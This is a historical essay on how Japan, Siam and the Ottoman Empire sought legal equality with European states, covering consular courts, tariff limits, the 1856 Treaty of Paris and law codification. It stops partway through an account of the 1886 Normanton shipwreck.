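# How Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire sought admission to European international society

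## What full membership meant, and what the three states lacked

Between the 1850s and the 1930s, Japan, Siam (now Thailand) and the Ottoman Empire, followed in 1923 by the Turkish Republic, kept their independence but lacked legal equality with the states of Europe and America. They signed treaties, sent envoys abroad and ran their own armies. But European judges usually tried Europeans accused of crimes there, and none of the three governments was free to raise its customs duties. All three spent decades trying to end these arrangements.

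Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire wanted full membership of international society, the group of states that treat one another as legal equals bound by common rules. In the nineteenth century, its European and American members decided who else belonged. Recognition here meant their acceptance that a state had the same sovereign rights as they did. A state could exchange ambassadors with them and still lack those rights. England had kept an ambassador at Constantinople since the 1580s, but in the 1850s British subjects there still lived largely under British law.

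### A law for members

Before European jurists came to treat the law of nations as belonging to a select group of states, earlier writers drew much of it from natural law, which in principle bound every people. They were also used to several kinds of court working side by side in one territory. In *A Victorian Embarrassment*, a study of the British debate over consuls' courts, Cobbing finds Edmund Burke still defending overlapping jurisdictions in India in the 1790s.

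The shift came with legal positivism, the doctrine that law consists of commands which a sovereign issues and can enforce. Kayaoglu's *Legal Imperialism* connects it chiefly with the English philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Austin. If law comes only from sovereigns, each sovereign ought to have sole authority inside its borders, and in 1836 the American jurist Henry Wheaton called exclusive power over civil and criminal legislation "an essential right of every independent state". A foreign court on a state's soil could then be justified only by that state's express agreement. The doctrine also left newcomers with little to appeal to until existing sovereigns admitted them, because the rules rested on those sovereigns' consent and practice.

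Kayaoglu thinks British officials and jurists sharpened the idea of sovereignty partly to keep Asian states outside it. In *The Evolution of International Law*, Anghie goes further and puts colonialism at the centre of the whole discipline, including its idea of sovereignty. Even if that goes too far, the arrangement suited Western governments. In *Das Mass der Zivilisation*, an essay for the Berlin arts centre HKW, Anghie points out that non-Western states had no hand in writing rules such as those of "free trade", yet Western governments treated resistance to these rules as a violation that could justify war.

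*The ‘Standard of Civilisation’ in World Politics* (Linklater 2016) cites the English lawyer John Westlake, who likened the family of nations to people who keep up "the rules of good breeding" and avoid those who do not. In 1883 the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into civilized, barbarous and savage zones. His barbarous zone included Japan and China, which in his scheme had real governments but not the right kind. European lawyers commonly put Siam and the Ottoman Empire there too. The zones were not divided by good order, since the new Latin American republics had full recognition however unstable they were. Hawai‘i gained full recognition in the 1840s, a couple of decades after its conversion to Christianity.

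Historians use the term "standard of civilization" for the loose set of legal and political conditions that European jurists said a state must meet before others would treat it as an equal. The usual list, which owes much to Gerrit Gong's 1984 book, begins with protection of foreigners' lives, liberty and property. The state also needed an organized government in control of its territory, published law with courts that applied it, permanent diplomatic relations on the European pattern, and armed forces that observed the laws of war. Europeans also held customs such as slavery, polygamy and infanticide against a candidate.

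No treaty contained this list, and no body examined candidates against it. In 1872 the British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, told Japanese envoys that Britain gave up jurisdiction over its subjects "in precise proportion to their advancement in enlightenment and civilization", but he did not say how this would be measured. Six years later Ueno Kagenori, Japan's minister in London, went to a conference of international lawyers in Frankfurt and pressed them to say what standard a state had to meet. Cobbing concludes that a stable standard never emerged.

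### A merchant accused of assault

If a British merchant knocked down a porter in Liverpool in about 1860, an English magistrate would hear the case, as he would if the merchant were French or Japanese. In Yokohama, Bangkok or Constantinople, the merchant would be protected by extraterritoriality, which exempted foreigners from local courts and left them under the law of their own state.

A British merchant who struck a Japanese porter in Yokohama went before the British consul. Under Article V of the *Treaty of Peace, Friendship, and Commerce* that Britain and Japan signed in 1858, the consul tried British subjects for crimes against Japanese and punished them under British law. If the porter had struck the merchant, Japanese officials would have tried the porter under Japanese law. A court that a state's consul or judges run on another state's soil to try their own nationals is called a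 consular court. By the mid-1880s Western states had forty-four of them in Japan's treaty ports, the harbours opened to foreign trade and residence.

In November 1860 Michael Moss, a young British trader who had been hunting near Edo (now Tokyo) against local law, shot and seriously wounded a Japanese guard while resisting arrest. The Japanese held him for some hours until the consul got him out. The consular court fined and deported him, and the foreign residents of Yokohama took up a collection to cover the fine. When Rutherford Alcock, the British minister, added three months in prison, the Supreme Court in Hong Kong overturned the sentence. Alcock complained of "boy consuls" and "lay justice", since the consuls had little legal training. Serious cases went to Hong Kong, where Japanese witnesses could not testify because their government still forbade its subjects to travel overseas. Largely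 to get round this problem, Britain set up a Supreme Court at Shanghai in 1865 with a judge who could travel.

The system in Bangkok was much the same, but it was established in two stages. The *Treaty of Friendship and Commerce between Great Britain and Siam* of 1855, usually known as the Bowring Treaty after the British negotiator Sir John Bowring, required the consul to punish English offenders under English law and to settle disputes between British and Siamese subjects jointly with Siamese officers. A supplementary agreement, which The Edinburgh Gazette printed in September 1856, removed most of the joint element. Under it, the consul alone decided any case, civil or criminal, in which the defendant was British. Siamese officials could attend, listen and receive copies of the proceedings. They could also ask the consul to punish grave offences such as wounding, but could not punish the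 offenders themselves.

In Constantinople, the Ottoman and foreign governments disagreed about who could try a foreigner. The older Ottoman grants generally let an Ottoman judge try a foreigner for a crime against an Ottoman subject, provided the consul or his interpreter was present, but foreign governments came to claim sole jurisdiction over such cases. In July 1905 a bomb meant for the sultan killed twenty-six people, and a Belgian named Charles Edouard Joris confessed to preparing and placing it. Belgium insisted that only a Belgian consular court could try him. The Ottoman government tried him anyway and sentenced him to death, but Belgium refused to accept the judgment and the Ottomans eventually released him. His case suggests that the cotton merchant, too, had little to fear from an Ottoman judge.

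The merchant also paid duty on his goods at rates set by treaty. On £100 of cotton cloth he owed £5 at Yokohama. At Bangkok he owed £3, payable in money or cloth, under the terms printed in The London Gazette in 1856. At Constantinople an Anglo-Ottoman convention of 1838 had fixed the charge at 3 per cent, plus another 2 per cent in place of internal taxes. Japan's first tariff had charged 35 per cent on alcohol and 20 per cent on most unlisted goods, but the powers pushed nearly all rates down to 5 per cent in 1866. The grievance went beyond low rates, because all three governments lacked tariff autonomy, the right to set their own customs duties, and with it the means to raise revenue or protect a new industry. Siam gave up even more, since it needed the British consul's approval to impose any new tax on a British subject beyond the land tax and the agreed customs duties.

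The most-favoured-nation clause made these terms very hard to undo. It is a promise to give one treaty partner any privilege granted to another, and Britain had it from Siam in Article X of the Bowring Treaty and from Japan in Article XXIII of the treaty of 1858. Neither article contained a matching promise to Siamese or Japanese subjects in Britain. If the United States, France and the Netherlands all agreed to let Japanese judges try their nationals but Britain refused, British merchants would keep their consular court. An American merchant could then reclaim the same privilege under the American clause, so the American concession would have no effect unless the United States had waived that clause too. Likewise, if Britain alone insisted on a 5 per cent duty on cloth, everyone's cloth would come in at 5 per cent.

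In July 1858 Townsend Harris, the American consul-general, signed a treaty with Japan that put cotton and woollen cloth in the general 20 per cent tariff class. Lord Elgin, signing for Britain four weeks later, had them moved to the 5 per cent class, and the lower rate spread to the other powers. Any privilege Japan granted to one treaty power was thus extended to the rest, but Japan needed all of them to agree before it could obtain a concession. Egypt, still formally Ottoman, also needed unanimous consent for its plan for mixed courts, in which foreign and local judges sit together. Its minister Nubar Pasha took the plan to the European capitals in 1867. He had to persuade seventeen powers, and the courts opened in 1875.

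The clause may also explain why small states such as Belgium, Greece and Switzerland held extraterritorial rights in the Ottoman Empire or China that they could hardly have extracted by themselves. Once a great power had obtained a privilege, other states could easily copy it. Kayaoglu uses these cases against explanations from power alone, along with the case of Latin America, which the clause does not easily explain. Western governments never imposed extraterritoriality there, although the republics were weak, foreign residents demanded the same immunity and their consuls lobbied for it. Membership of international society seems to have given the republics protection that their own strength did not.

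### Where each state started

The Ottoman case was the oldest of the three and the strangest, because the privileges that foreigners came to claim as rights had begun as the sultan's personal gifts. These grants, called capitulations, gave foreigners legal and commercial privileges. The name comes from the Latin for the chapters of a document and has nothing to do with surrender. Sultans issued them to Venetian, Genoese and other merchants to attract trade, at a time when the empire had little to fear from its trading partners. Historians often date the first French grant to 1536, but that text may have been only a draft, and the evidence for the grant of 1569 is stronger. According to Cobbing, the capitulations became contractual with the French treaty of 1740. By the nineteenth century Europeans regarded them as inherent rights, which they justified by pointing to the defects of Ottoman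 justice.

The privileges had also spread beyond visiting merchants. Consuls extended protection to local clients, known as protégés, and Greeks and Armenians obtained British passports without any obvious claim to them. In one much-repeated story, a merchant at Damietta, in Egypt, represented fifteen or sixteen nations at once. In 1856 the great powers admitted the empire to the Concert of Europe, their practice of settling European questions jointly, but left the capitulations in place.

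Siam and Japan received the system already developed, after Britain had introduced it to China in 1843. For Siam, the change came with the Bowring Treaty. An earlier British treaty, of 1826, had regulated the dues on ships. Tarling (1962) explains in *Mission of Sir John Bowring* that the new treaty replaced royal monopolies with import and export duties, opened the rice trade and brought in a consul with jurisdiction. Siam kept some safeguards, including the right to ban exports of rice, salt and fish when it feared a shortage, and British warships needed permission to come up the river to Bangkok. It also took on the unusual duty of lending the consul enough men to enforce his authority over British subjects when no British warship was at hand.

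Japan gave up jurisdiction over foreigners in steps. Its treaty with Russia of February 1855 and a Dutch convention of 1855–56 left Russians and Dutch in Japan under their own law. An American convention of June 1857 (text in "The World and Japan" Database) put Americans who committed offences in Japan under their own consul. Harris's *Treaty of Amity and Commerce* of July 1858 added a fixed tariff, and the Dutch, Russians, British and French signed similar treaties by October. Japan signed without fighting, but Harris had warned the Japanese that Britain was ready for war, exaggerating letters from Bowring. Lord Grey, a former colonial secretary, later told the House of Lords that Japan had been coerced into all these treaties.

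Critics came to call such agreements unequal treaties because they gave foreigners legal and tariff privileges without equal rights in return. Japan could post consuls in British ports, for instance, but they could not try a Japanese sailor who started a fight in Liverpool.

Either side could ask for treaty revision, starting in 1866 for Siam and in July 1872 for Japan. Revision meant negotiating to remove extraterritoriality and the tariff limits. The treaties had no expiry date, so the old terms continued if the talks failed. Frederick Marshall, an Englishman working for the Japanese legation in Paris, mocked this in 1874 with an imaginary consul who tells the people of the Gobi Desert that "revision gives no rights to you, it only gives rights to us".

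| State | Lost jurisdiction over foreigners | Regained it | Lost control of tariffs | Regained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire, then Turkey | Sixteenth century onward, by capitulation; on a contractual footing from 1740 | 1923 | 1838, though earlier capitulations had already limited duties | 1929 |
| Siam | 1855 | 1937 (Kayaoglu) or 1938 (Cobbing) | 1855 | 1927, with limits on some British goods into the 1930s |
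| Japan | 1855–58, treaty by treaty | 1899 | 1858 | 1911 |

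## The Ottoman Empire's admission to the Concert of Europe in 1856

The Ottoman Empire was the first of the three states to get a written promise of membership, as a result of a war with Russia. In 1853 Russia claimed a right to protect the sultan's Orthodox Christian subjects and occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, two Ottoman principalities on the lower Danube. The Ottomans declared war that October. In November Russian guns killed about 3,000 Ottoman sailors within a few hours at Sinope, on the Black Sea. Baumgart (1972), in *Der Friede von Paris 1856*, regards Sinope as a legitimate act of war, but thinks the public fury it caused in Britain and France persuaded both governments to fight. They entered the war in March 1854, and the kingdom of Sardinia joined them the next year. Austria stayed out of the fighting but occupied the principalities itself, and pushed Russia towards peace with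 an ultimatum in December 1855.

Britain, France and Austria wanted the empire to survive because it stood between Russia and the Mediterranean. An alliance alone would not have been enough, because Russia had since 1774 made a series of bilateral treaties with the Ottomans and cited them to justify its demands. Admitting the empire to the Concert of Europe would make any Russian quarrel with the sultan a matter for every great power. The Ottomans had so far stayed outside the Concert, partly by choice. *Ottoman Empire* (Smiley and Genell, 2022) attributes their absence from the peace settlement at Vienna in 1814–15 to the influence of a court faction that saw European politics as intrigue and deception.

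The terms of admission took shape in the spring of 1855, at peace talks in Vienna that failed. The Ottoman foreign minister, Ali Pasha, proposed that the powers declare the empire "an integral part" of the system that public law had established among European states. *The Vienna Conferences*, a report in the London weekly *The Leader*, printed both his text and the Allies' version. The Allies kept his clause promising respect for Ottoman territory but dropped the words "an integral part". In their version the Porte, as Europeans called the Ottoman government, would merely "participate in the advantages" of the system. The Russians accepted Ali's principle but added that they were not pledging to guarantee anyone's territory. One of them also asked to negotiate separately with the Ottomans, but the other delegates refused.

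### The sultan's offer

On 18 February 1856, a week before the peace congress opened in Paris, Sultan Abd al-Majid issued a reform edict, the *Hatt-ı Hümâyun*. In it he promised institutions worthy of the position his empire held "among civilized nations". He opened government posts and state schools to subjects of every faith, and promised them equal taxes. Criminal and commercial cases between Muslims and non-Muslims would go before tribunals that accepted witnesses of any religion. Officials would draw up penal and commercial codes and publish them in all the languages of the empire. He also promised to abolish torture, publish annual budgets and encourage banks. Foreigners would be able to own land once their governments had reached an agreement with his.

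Much of this matched what European jurists asked of a candidate, since European diplomats had largely set the programme. *The Hatt-i Humayun of 1856 and the Climate of Its Reception* (Davison, 1963) describes meetings throughout January between Ali, by then grand vizier, his foreign minister Fuad Pasha and the British, French and Austrian envoys. The envoys wanted the text finished before the congress so that Russia would have no hand in it. The Allies had first wanted guarantees specifically for Christians. Ali objected that these would infringe the sultan's sovereignty, and the talks moved on to reforms for all Ottoman subjects. The Ottomans also got some of the British demands softened, with French and Austrian help, but Davison still calls the result "essentially made in Europe".

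The edict did not mention the Koran or the sacred law, and many Muslims saw it as surrendering a ruling position their ancestors had won in battle. Some Greek Christians complained that the state now put them together with the Jews. Reşid Pasha, an older reformer then out of office, called it an edict of concessions. He objected that mentioning it in the peace treaty would damage the state's independence, though he was apparently telling his European friends that the edict did not go far enough.

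### What Article VII contained

Article VII of the Treaty of Paris, signed on 30 March 1856, admitted the Ottoman Empire "to participate in the advantages of the Public Law and System ...". No non-Christian state had been invited before. The six other signatories (Britain, Austria, France, Prussia, Russia and Sardinia) each promised to respect the empire's independence and territorial integrity. They jointly guaranteed "the strict observance of that engagement" and agreed to treat any act that threatened it as "a question of general interest".

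That last phrase gave the powers grounds to confer but did not oblige any of them to send troops. Article VIII required the Porte and any signatory with which it had a serious dispute to let the others mediate before either side used force. Britain, Austria and France went further in a separate *Treaty between Her Majesty, the Emperor of Austria, and the Emperor of the French*, signed on 15 April. They guaranteed the empire's independence and integrity, and agreed to regard any breach of the March treaty as a cause for war.

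The reform edict appeared in Article IX. The powers acknowledged its "high value" and accepted that it gave them no right to interfere, together or separately, between the sultan and his subjects. Historians disagree about whether this protected him. Davison thinks the disclaimer helped the Ottomans save face. Smiley and Genell think the article undercut Ottoman sovereignty by making non-intervention conditional on better treatment of Christians. Augusti, in *What Kind of End for the Ottoman Empire?*, calls it a device for bringing about intervention. The wording counts against them because it contains no such condition. But Reşid's worry was reasonable, because once the edict was in a treaty, a foreign government could complain that the sultan had broken his word. Russia later went to war on roughly that ground.

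### What the powers kept back

Ali Pasha, who led the Ottoman delegation in Paris, argued that the capitulations did not fit the empire's new status. He said that foreign jurisdiction created "a multiplicity of Governments within the Government" and so blocked every improvement, and that it contributed to the obstacles to trade that the Europeans wanted removed. The other delegates agreed that there was a problem. They promised to hold a conference on it in Constantinople after the peace, on the understanding that any changes would depend on Ottoman legal reforms.

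The conference never met. Britain instead reformed its own consular courts. A report it commissioned on its untrained consuls led in 1857 to a British Supreme Court at Constantinople with professional judges. By 1867 foreigners had gained the right to own Ottoman land, much as the sultan had offered, but their consular courts continued to operate. Ottoman ministers kept raising the issue of the capitulations until 1914, when they cancelled them without foreign consent.

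The peace treaty itself placed other limits on the new member. Articles XI and XIII closed the Black Sea to warships and barred both the sultan and the tsar from keeping naval arsenals on its coast. Each could keep only a few light vessels there for coastal service, and they could not change the number without the consent of the other signatories. These terms hurt Russia more, since the Ottomans could still keep a fleet on the other side of the Bosphorus. Ali himself had said at Vienna that limiting the naval forces in the Black Sea was the only practicable and honourable solution. Still, the empire had been on the winning side and came out of the war with less freedom on its own coast.

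The terms for the Danube were harder to reconcile with Ottoman independence. Moldavia, Wallachia and Serbia remained under the sultan, but the powers now guaranteed their privileges collectively. If disorder broke out in Moldavia or Wallachia, the sultan had to consult the other signatories about restoring order, and armed intervention required their prior agreement. He kept his garrisons in Serbia, but needed the same agreement for any intervention there. The treaty also set up a commission, in which the Ottoman delegate had one of seven votes, to clear the mouths of the river and charge duties on shipping.

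The Ottoman Empire was on the winning side of the war, and its delegate could sign the treaty beside the Russian delegate and hold the same vote on a river commission. Neither changed the consular courts, so an Englishman who robbed a shop in Constantinople still answered only to his consul. Russia lost the war, and the treaty took land and naval rights from it, but nobody in Paris suggested that Englishmen who committed crimes in Russia should answer only to their consuls.

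Membership did bring some benefits. Britain and France backed Ottoman bonds and opened the world's capital markets to the empire (Alloul and Martykánová 2021), though the loans later proved ruinous. Many Europeans took access to credit as a sign that a country was civilized and trustworthy.

### Subject of international law or member of a club

For decades most textbooks taught that Article VII had for the first time made the Ottoman Empire a subject of international law, able to hold rights and duties under it. The jurist H. A. Smith disputed this in *Great Britain and the Law of Nations* (1932). He argued that the empire had exchanged envoys and made treaties with European states for centuries, and that general international law already applied to it. The alleged recognition also seemed to have made no practical difference. Smith concluded that the article had only admitted the empire to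 the group of European states that dated from the Vienna settlement of 1815.

Smith gave little evidence. In *The Treaty of Paris and Turkey's Status in International Law*, Wood (1943) looked for some. Two earlier treaties are especially hard to reconcile with the textbook view. The 1774 peace between Russia and the Ottomans allowed the princes of Moldavia and Wallachia to keep agents at Constantinople, who were to enjoy the *droit des gens*, the law of nations. In 1791 Austria and the Ottomans promised each other's ministers all the privileges of the same law. The parties could hardly have agreed to these terms if the law of nations did not apply at Constantinople. Smiley and Genell add that when Russia declared war in 1828, it described its treaties with the sultan as having placed his frontiers "under the protection of the Law of Nations".

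Wood also looked at how people discussed Article VII at the time. In Parliament, one of the movers of the official address on the peace spent only one sentence on the admission. Another said that Turkey had been "received under the common law of Europe", a phrase that either side could cite in its support. A German diplomatic history of 1858 devoted a section to Turkey's entry into "the European system" without mentioning any fundamental change in its relation to international law.

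Some of Wood's material supports the opposite view. Lord Stowell, the leading British admiralty judge of the Napoleonic period, held that Ottoman subjects did not have "exactly the same Law of Nations with ourselves", and so he did not hold them to its full rigour. August Wilhelm Heffter, a German jurist whose writings carried weight with governments, wrote in 1855 that Europeans applied their law to outsiders only voluntarily, as far as they expected the same in return. By 1866 the French edition of Heffter's book credited Article VII with bringing Turkey into the "communion" of European public law, so at least one influential textbook changed its account after the treaty.

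The treaty's wording supports Smith. Article XV made the rules for the Danube part of "the Public Law of Europe", so the phrase there meant arrangements that the powers had agreed among themselves, as at Vienna. Article XII used a different expression, "the principles of International Law", for the admission of consuls to Black Sea ports, and applied it to both Russia and the Porte. The signatories are therefore unlikely to have thought they were bringing the Porte under international law for the first time. Adanir (2005), in *Turkey's entry into the Concert of Europe*, takes a middle position, arguing that Europeans had since the eighteenth century treated the empire in practice as a state that observed their public law, and that they formally recognised this in 1856. Ünyılmaz (2019), in *Avrupa Uygarlık Eşiğinde Bâbıâli*, likewise thinks the treaty probably had only a partial effect.

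The dispute over when the empire entered international law mattered for Ali's case against the capitulations. If it had entered only in 1856, he could argue that special rules for an outsider should now lapse. But if it had already belonged while the capitulations were in force, Article VII gave him no new legal argument against them. The article did give the empire a place in the Concert, which Baumgart describes as a political institution rather than a legal one. The empire could therefore expect the other powers to consult it, but it had no court in which to enforce a claim.

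Augusti is harsher and calls the admission to mere "advantages" meaningless. She also thinks the Ottomans lacked the means to understand what was happening to them. That seems unfair to Ali, who had asked for "an integral part" in 1855, received less, and identified the main omission before the congress ended. The historian Cemil Aydin, whom Augusti cites for the opposing view, thinks the empire won a legitimate right to international existence in 1856. Ottoman diplomats certainly used the treaty to claim that right.

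### The guarantee in use

The first test came in the autumn of 1870, when Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the Black Sea clauses. France, one of the three guarantors of April 1856, was losing a war with Prussia. Russia's announcement was a cause for war under the April treaty, but the other two guarantors, Britain and Austria, did not fight. The powers met in London, where in January 1871 they declared that no state could release itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties. In March they agreed to release Russia from the clauses. The Ottomans also regained the right to a Black Sea fleet, so legally they lost nothing, but they had learned that the guarantors would not fight to uphold the settlement.

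The second test concerned territory. A revolt broke out in Herzegovina in 1875 and spread, and the great powers came to Constantinople to demand self-government for Bosnia, Herzegovina and Bulgaria. Ottoman officials rejected the demands, saying they would destroy the sultan's authority and violate the promise of non-intervention made in Paris. In April 1877 Russia declared war, saying that the Ottoman government had refused to carry out reforms for Balkan Christians. The Ottomans protested that this was "contrary to the rules universally observed by civilized states". No guarantor came to their defence, and Britain sent warships towards Constantinople only when the Russian army was close to the city.

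The Congress of Berlin settled the war in 1878. Serbia, Montenegro and Romania became independent. Bulgaria became a principality only nominally under the sultan, and Eastern Rumelia, to its south, became a self-governing province. Austria-Hungary occupied Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Britain took over Cyprus under a separate agreement with the sultan. Two of the three guarantors of 1856 had thus taken control of Ottoman territory, and France did the same in Tunis three years later.

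The Concert was still of some use to the Ottomans in 1878. In March Russia had dictated a peace that created a huge Bulgaria. The other powers, alarmed by the prospect of a large Russian client in the Balkans, made Russia accept a much smaller one, which returned Macedonia to the sultan. The English jurist T. E. Holland compared the settlements of Paris in 1856 and Berlin in 1878 in *The European Concert in the Eastern Question* (1885). In both, the powers asserted that the fate of the empire was a matter for all of them, not for Russia alone. In 1856 they had also promised to preserve the empire, but by 1878, Holland noted, nobody spoke of guaranteeing its integrity any more. The Ottomans attended both congresses, but at Berlin the other powers spent much of the time deciding which Ottoman provinces to take away.

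Even after this, the Ottoman foreign ministry kept relying on treaties. Smiley and Genell describe how it set up an Office of Legal Counsel with two permanent advisers, who wrote scores of opinions defending the sultan's sovereignty. Ottoman diplomats continued to cite the treaty of 1856 until the First World War.

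## Law codes and treaty revision in the Ottoman Empire and Japan

The powers said they kept their consular courts in the Ottoman Empire after 1856 because Ottoman law was not yet fit to replace them. In 1868 the British foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, told the House of Commons that extraterritorial jurisdiction was "in itself an evil" that only necessity could justify, according to Hansard's *Consular Courts in Turkey and Egypt*. He said Britain could give it up once it was satisfied that "an independent and impartial tribunal" would take its place. Granville applied the same test in his answer to the Japanese envoys in 1872, as Cobbing notes in *A Victorian Embarrassment*.

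The Ottoman and Japanese governments both understood treaty revision as a bargain. They would write their law into systematic published codes, on models that a European lawyer would recognise, and in return the consular courts would close. The Ottomans started first and had most of their codes by 1880, but the powers refused to give up the courts. Japan got its revised treaty in July 1894, before its civil code was in force and before it had won a war against another state.

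### French codes and the Mecelle

In 1839 Sultan Abd al-Majid issued the Edict of Gülhane, which promised his subjects security of life and property, regular taxes and public trials. It opened the Tanzimat ("reorganization"), a period of reform that lasted until 1876. Slys (2014) argues in *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire* that the wish to be rid of foreign consular courts drove much of the new legislation, though she allows for other causes. The dates of the later codes fit her argument better than those of the early ones, because in the first half of the century the government was fairly relaxed about consular courts, which resembled the courts it let its own Christian and Jewish communities run.

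The Ottoman Empire issued a short penal code in 1840. Its commercial code of 1850 was largely the French one, and its new penal code of 1858 was based on Napoleon's of 1810. Codes of commercial procedure and maritime trade, also based on French law, followed in the early 1860s. Since 1840, suits between Ottomans and foreigners had gone to mixed commercial tribunals, where Ottoman judges sat with merchants.

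Civil law was more contentious. Ali Pasha, who had argued in Paris against the capitulations, wanted to translate the French Civil Code. Ahmed Cevdet Pasha, a historian trained in Islamic law, persuaded the government to codify Islamic law instead and led the commission that drafted the code. Between 1869 and 1876 the commission issued the Mecelle, a civil code in sixteen books and 1,851 articles. It opens with ninety-nine general maxims, such as the rule that doubt does not cancel certainty, then covers subjects including sale, hire, surety, partnership and evidence. A judge or a merchant could now look up a rule by its number. The Mecelle left out marriage, divorce and inheritance, which remained with each community's religious courts.

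From 1864 the government also built up a network of state courts, called *nizamiye*, in which Muslim and non-Muslim judges sat together and applied the new codes. In 1879 it gave them public prosecutors and codes of civil and criminal procedure, again largely French. But the older courts continued to operate. Slys, following Kayaoglu, counts five kinds of court in the empire: Islamic, communal, consular, mixed and *nizamiye*. One dispute could fall under several of them.

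In the 1850s Edmund Hornby, whom Britain had sent to report on its consular courts, complained that in an Ottoman court "nobody knows the law, which is about to be applied". A judge, he said, might twist a sentence of the Koran or a clause of the commercial code, or combine the two. By 1880 his complaint was no longer fair to the written law on contracts or crime, though it may still have been fair to some of the judges. *History of the Ottoman Empire* attributes the slow application of new laws to the empire's size, mixed population and poor communications, and to the reformers' inexperience.

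### The answers to the Ottomans

Ottoman ministers asked for an end to extraterritoriality in 1862, 1867, 1871 and 1881. Slys finds that each time the European governments replied that the Ottoman legal system was not ready. They did not specify which laws or courts would make it ready.

In a debate in 1868, Austen Henry Layard, a member of Parliament who had served at the embassy in Constantinople, accused the powers of breaking the promise they had made in Paris. He said the sultan had offered foreigners the right to own land on the assumption that the capitulations would change, but Britain and France had pressed him for that right and done nothing about the capitulations. Layard also cited Simmons, an embassy interpreter who had attended Ottoman trials of foreigners for many years and had almost never seen an injustice. Another member, Henry Labouchere, thought the empire's mixed courts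 were as impartial as the courts of Spain or Portugal, where British consuls did not try Britons.

One interpreter's opinion is weak evidence, but Stanley said the facts were not in dispute. He worried about the judges' independence and doubted that those in Egypt would rule against a despotic government when it was a party to the case. He was also unwilling to extend the Egyptian plan for mixed courts to the rest of the empire, because its provinces were "in various stages of civilization".

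Some Europeans had advised the Egyptians to set up their courts first and let foreigners see how well they worked. Layard pointed out that as long as the consular courts stayed open, some foreign defendants would accept the new courts and others would go to their consul. No one could be relied on to enforce the new courts' judgments, so the courts had little chance to earn a reputation. The Ottomans faced the same difficulty at Constantinople.

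Foreign privileges also hindered the better government that the powers said they wanted. In 1864 the Ottoman admiralty proposed to improve the harbour of Constantinople and pay for it with moderate anchorage dues. It had buoys and mooring chains brought from England, but the European legations rejected the dues. When the government taxed horses, the Russian and French embassies objected that the capitulations exempted their subjects. The government dropped the tax because it could not make its own subjects pay a tax that foreigners would not. Some Maltese once sued the commander of the port, a British officer in Ottoman service, in the British consular court. He had removed them from a ship they were believed to have seized. The court ruled against him in his absence and was about to have him arrested when the case went to London, where the British government's lawyers had it dropped.

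The Ottomans made one small gain in jurisdiction over foreigners. Under the law of 1867, foreigners could own land only if their governments accepted Ottoman courts in disputes over it. Britain signed a protocol accepting this in 1868. Where the nearest consul was more than nine hours' journey away, the protocol also let local councils hear small claims and petty offences without a consul's delegate. In return, the sultan granted foreigners the right to own land, the one concession that the powers had been asking him for.

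French officials were harder to satisfy than British ones. Todd's study of Egypt, *Beneath Sovereignty* (2018), finds that Britain used its courts to encourage legal reform in the Ottoman world, while France tried to widen its privileges for political and economic gain. In September 1873 Egyptian police sealed a beerhouse in Cairo whose French owner had not paid her rent for two years. They were enforcing a judgment of the local commercial court, but the French consul called it a flagrant violation of the capitulations and put his own seals on the door. Foreign ministry lawyers in Paris rejected the owner's complaint after finding that the Egyptian court's procedure and decision both agreed with French commercial law. Egypt could therefore win an individual case by applying a code that French lawyers recognised, but such cases did not persuade France to withdraw its consuls.

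In October 1881, two years after the new codes of procedure, the Ottoman foreign ministry sent the embassies a circular that tried to end the system. Every embassy rejected it, arguing that the sultan could not cancel treaties without the other parties' consent. Earlier agreements signed by the Ottomans supported this argument. Their 1838 commercial convention with Britain confirmed British privileges "now and for ever", which, in Todd's view, turned a free concession into an international obligation. They had also signed the London declaration of 1871, which laid down the rule the embassies cited.

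Benoit, in *Etude sur les capitulations* (1890), described the exchange from the French side. The Ottoman government had set up mixed tribunals, adopted codes largely borrowed from France and let foreigners buy land. In return, it asked for the abolition of the capitulations, which it had not yet obtained.

### Japan's first attempts

In December 1871 Iwakura Tomomi, one of the most senior members of the Japanese government, left Yokohama with several other ministers and dozens of officials and students. They were to visit all the treaty powers, study their institutions and sound them out about treaty revision. Washington welcomed them so warmly that they tried to negotiate a new treaty immediately. Two of them, Okubo Toshimichi and Ito Hirobumi, went back to Tokyo for authority to sign. By the time they returned, the others had realised that the other powers could use the most-favoured-nation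 clause to claim any concession made to the Americans, and the mission dropped the idea.

In London, Granville mentioned that Egyptian courts might soon try civil cases involving foreigners. The mission sent one of its members, Fukuchi Gen'ichiro, to look into it. According to Cobbing, he and a Buddhist priest who went with him were the first Japanese visitors to reach Constantinople. Fukuchi recommended mixed courts on the Egyptian model as a "lesser evil".

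The Japanese government replaced the feudal domains with prefectures in 1871, which allowed it to make one law for the whole country. Its early penal codes still drew on Chinese models. Then Gustave Boissonade, a French jurist in Japanese service, drafted a penal code and a code of criminal procedure, which came into force on 1 January 1882. The new penal code forbade judges to punish an act that no law had made a crime. The government had abolished judicial torture a few years earlier.

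Meanwhile the foreign minister, Terashima Munenori, tried to regain control of tariffs before seeking jurisdiction over foreigners. In 1878 the United States agreed to let Japan set its own duties if all the other treaty powers did the same. Britain refused, so the agreement never took effect. In 1879 Britain opened a new Court for Japan, which suggested that it did not expect to give up its jurisdiction there soon. The same year the English jurist Travers Twiss reported on a survey of "Eastern nations" to the Institut de Droit International, a society of international lawyers. He found that these nations understood treaty obligations as Europeans did, but that consular jurisdiction was still necessary there. At that point European jurists saw Japan and the Ottoman Empire as being in much the same position.

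### Foreign judges in Japanese courts

Inoue Kaoru, who replaced Terashima, dealt with all the powers together. At a preliminary conference in Tokyo in 1882, he offered to open the interior of Japan to foreigners if they would obey Japanese law there. Until then, Japan had confined foreign residents and merchants to the treaty ports and a limited area around them. The powers consulted one another before they answered. Kayaoglu finds many letters in the British files in which officials ask other governments how they would respond to Japan's demands, and little sign that any power tried to win favour in Tokyo by departing from the common position.

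The full conference opened in May 1886. In June the British and German envoys proposed a plan for mixed courts, and by April 1887 the delegates had agreed on terms. Japan would open the whole country within two years. It would complete its codes on Western principles and send them to the foreign governments. Cases involving foreigners would go to Japanese courts with a majority of foreign judges. After a transitional period, the consular courts would close.

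A shipwreck in the middle of the conference made the courts a popular issue. On 24 October 1886 the British freighter *Normanton* struck a rock in a storm off the Japanese coast. The British officers and crew escaped in the lifeboats, but all twenty-five Japanese passengers drowned. The British court at Hyogo cleared the captain and crew of misconduct. Kayaoglu notes that similar cases with European passengers often led to convictions for murder or manslaughter. After an outcry in the Japanese press, a second British court convicted the captain of manslaughter and jailed him for three months.

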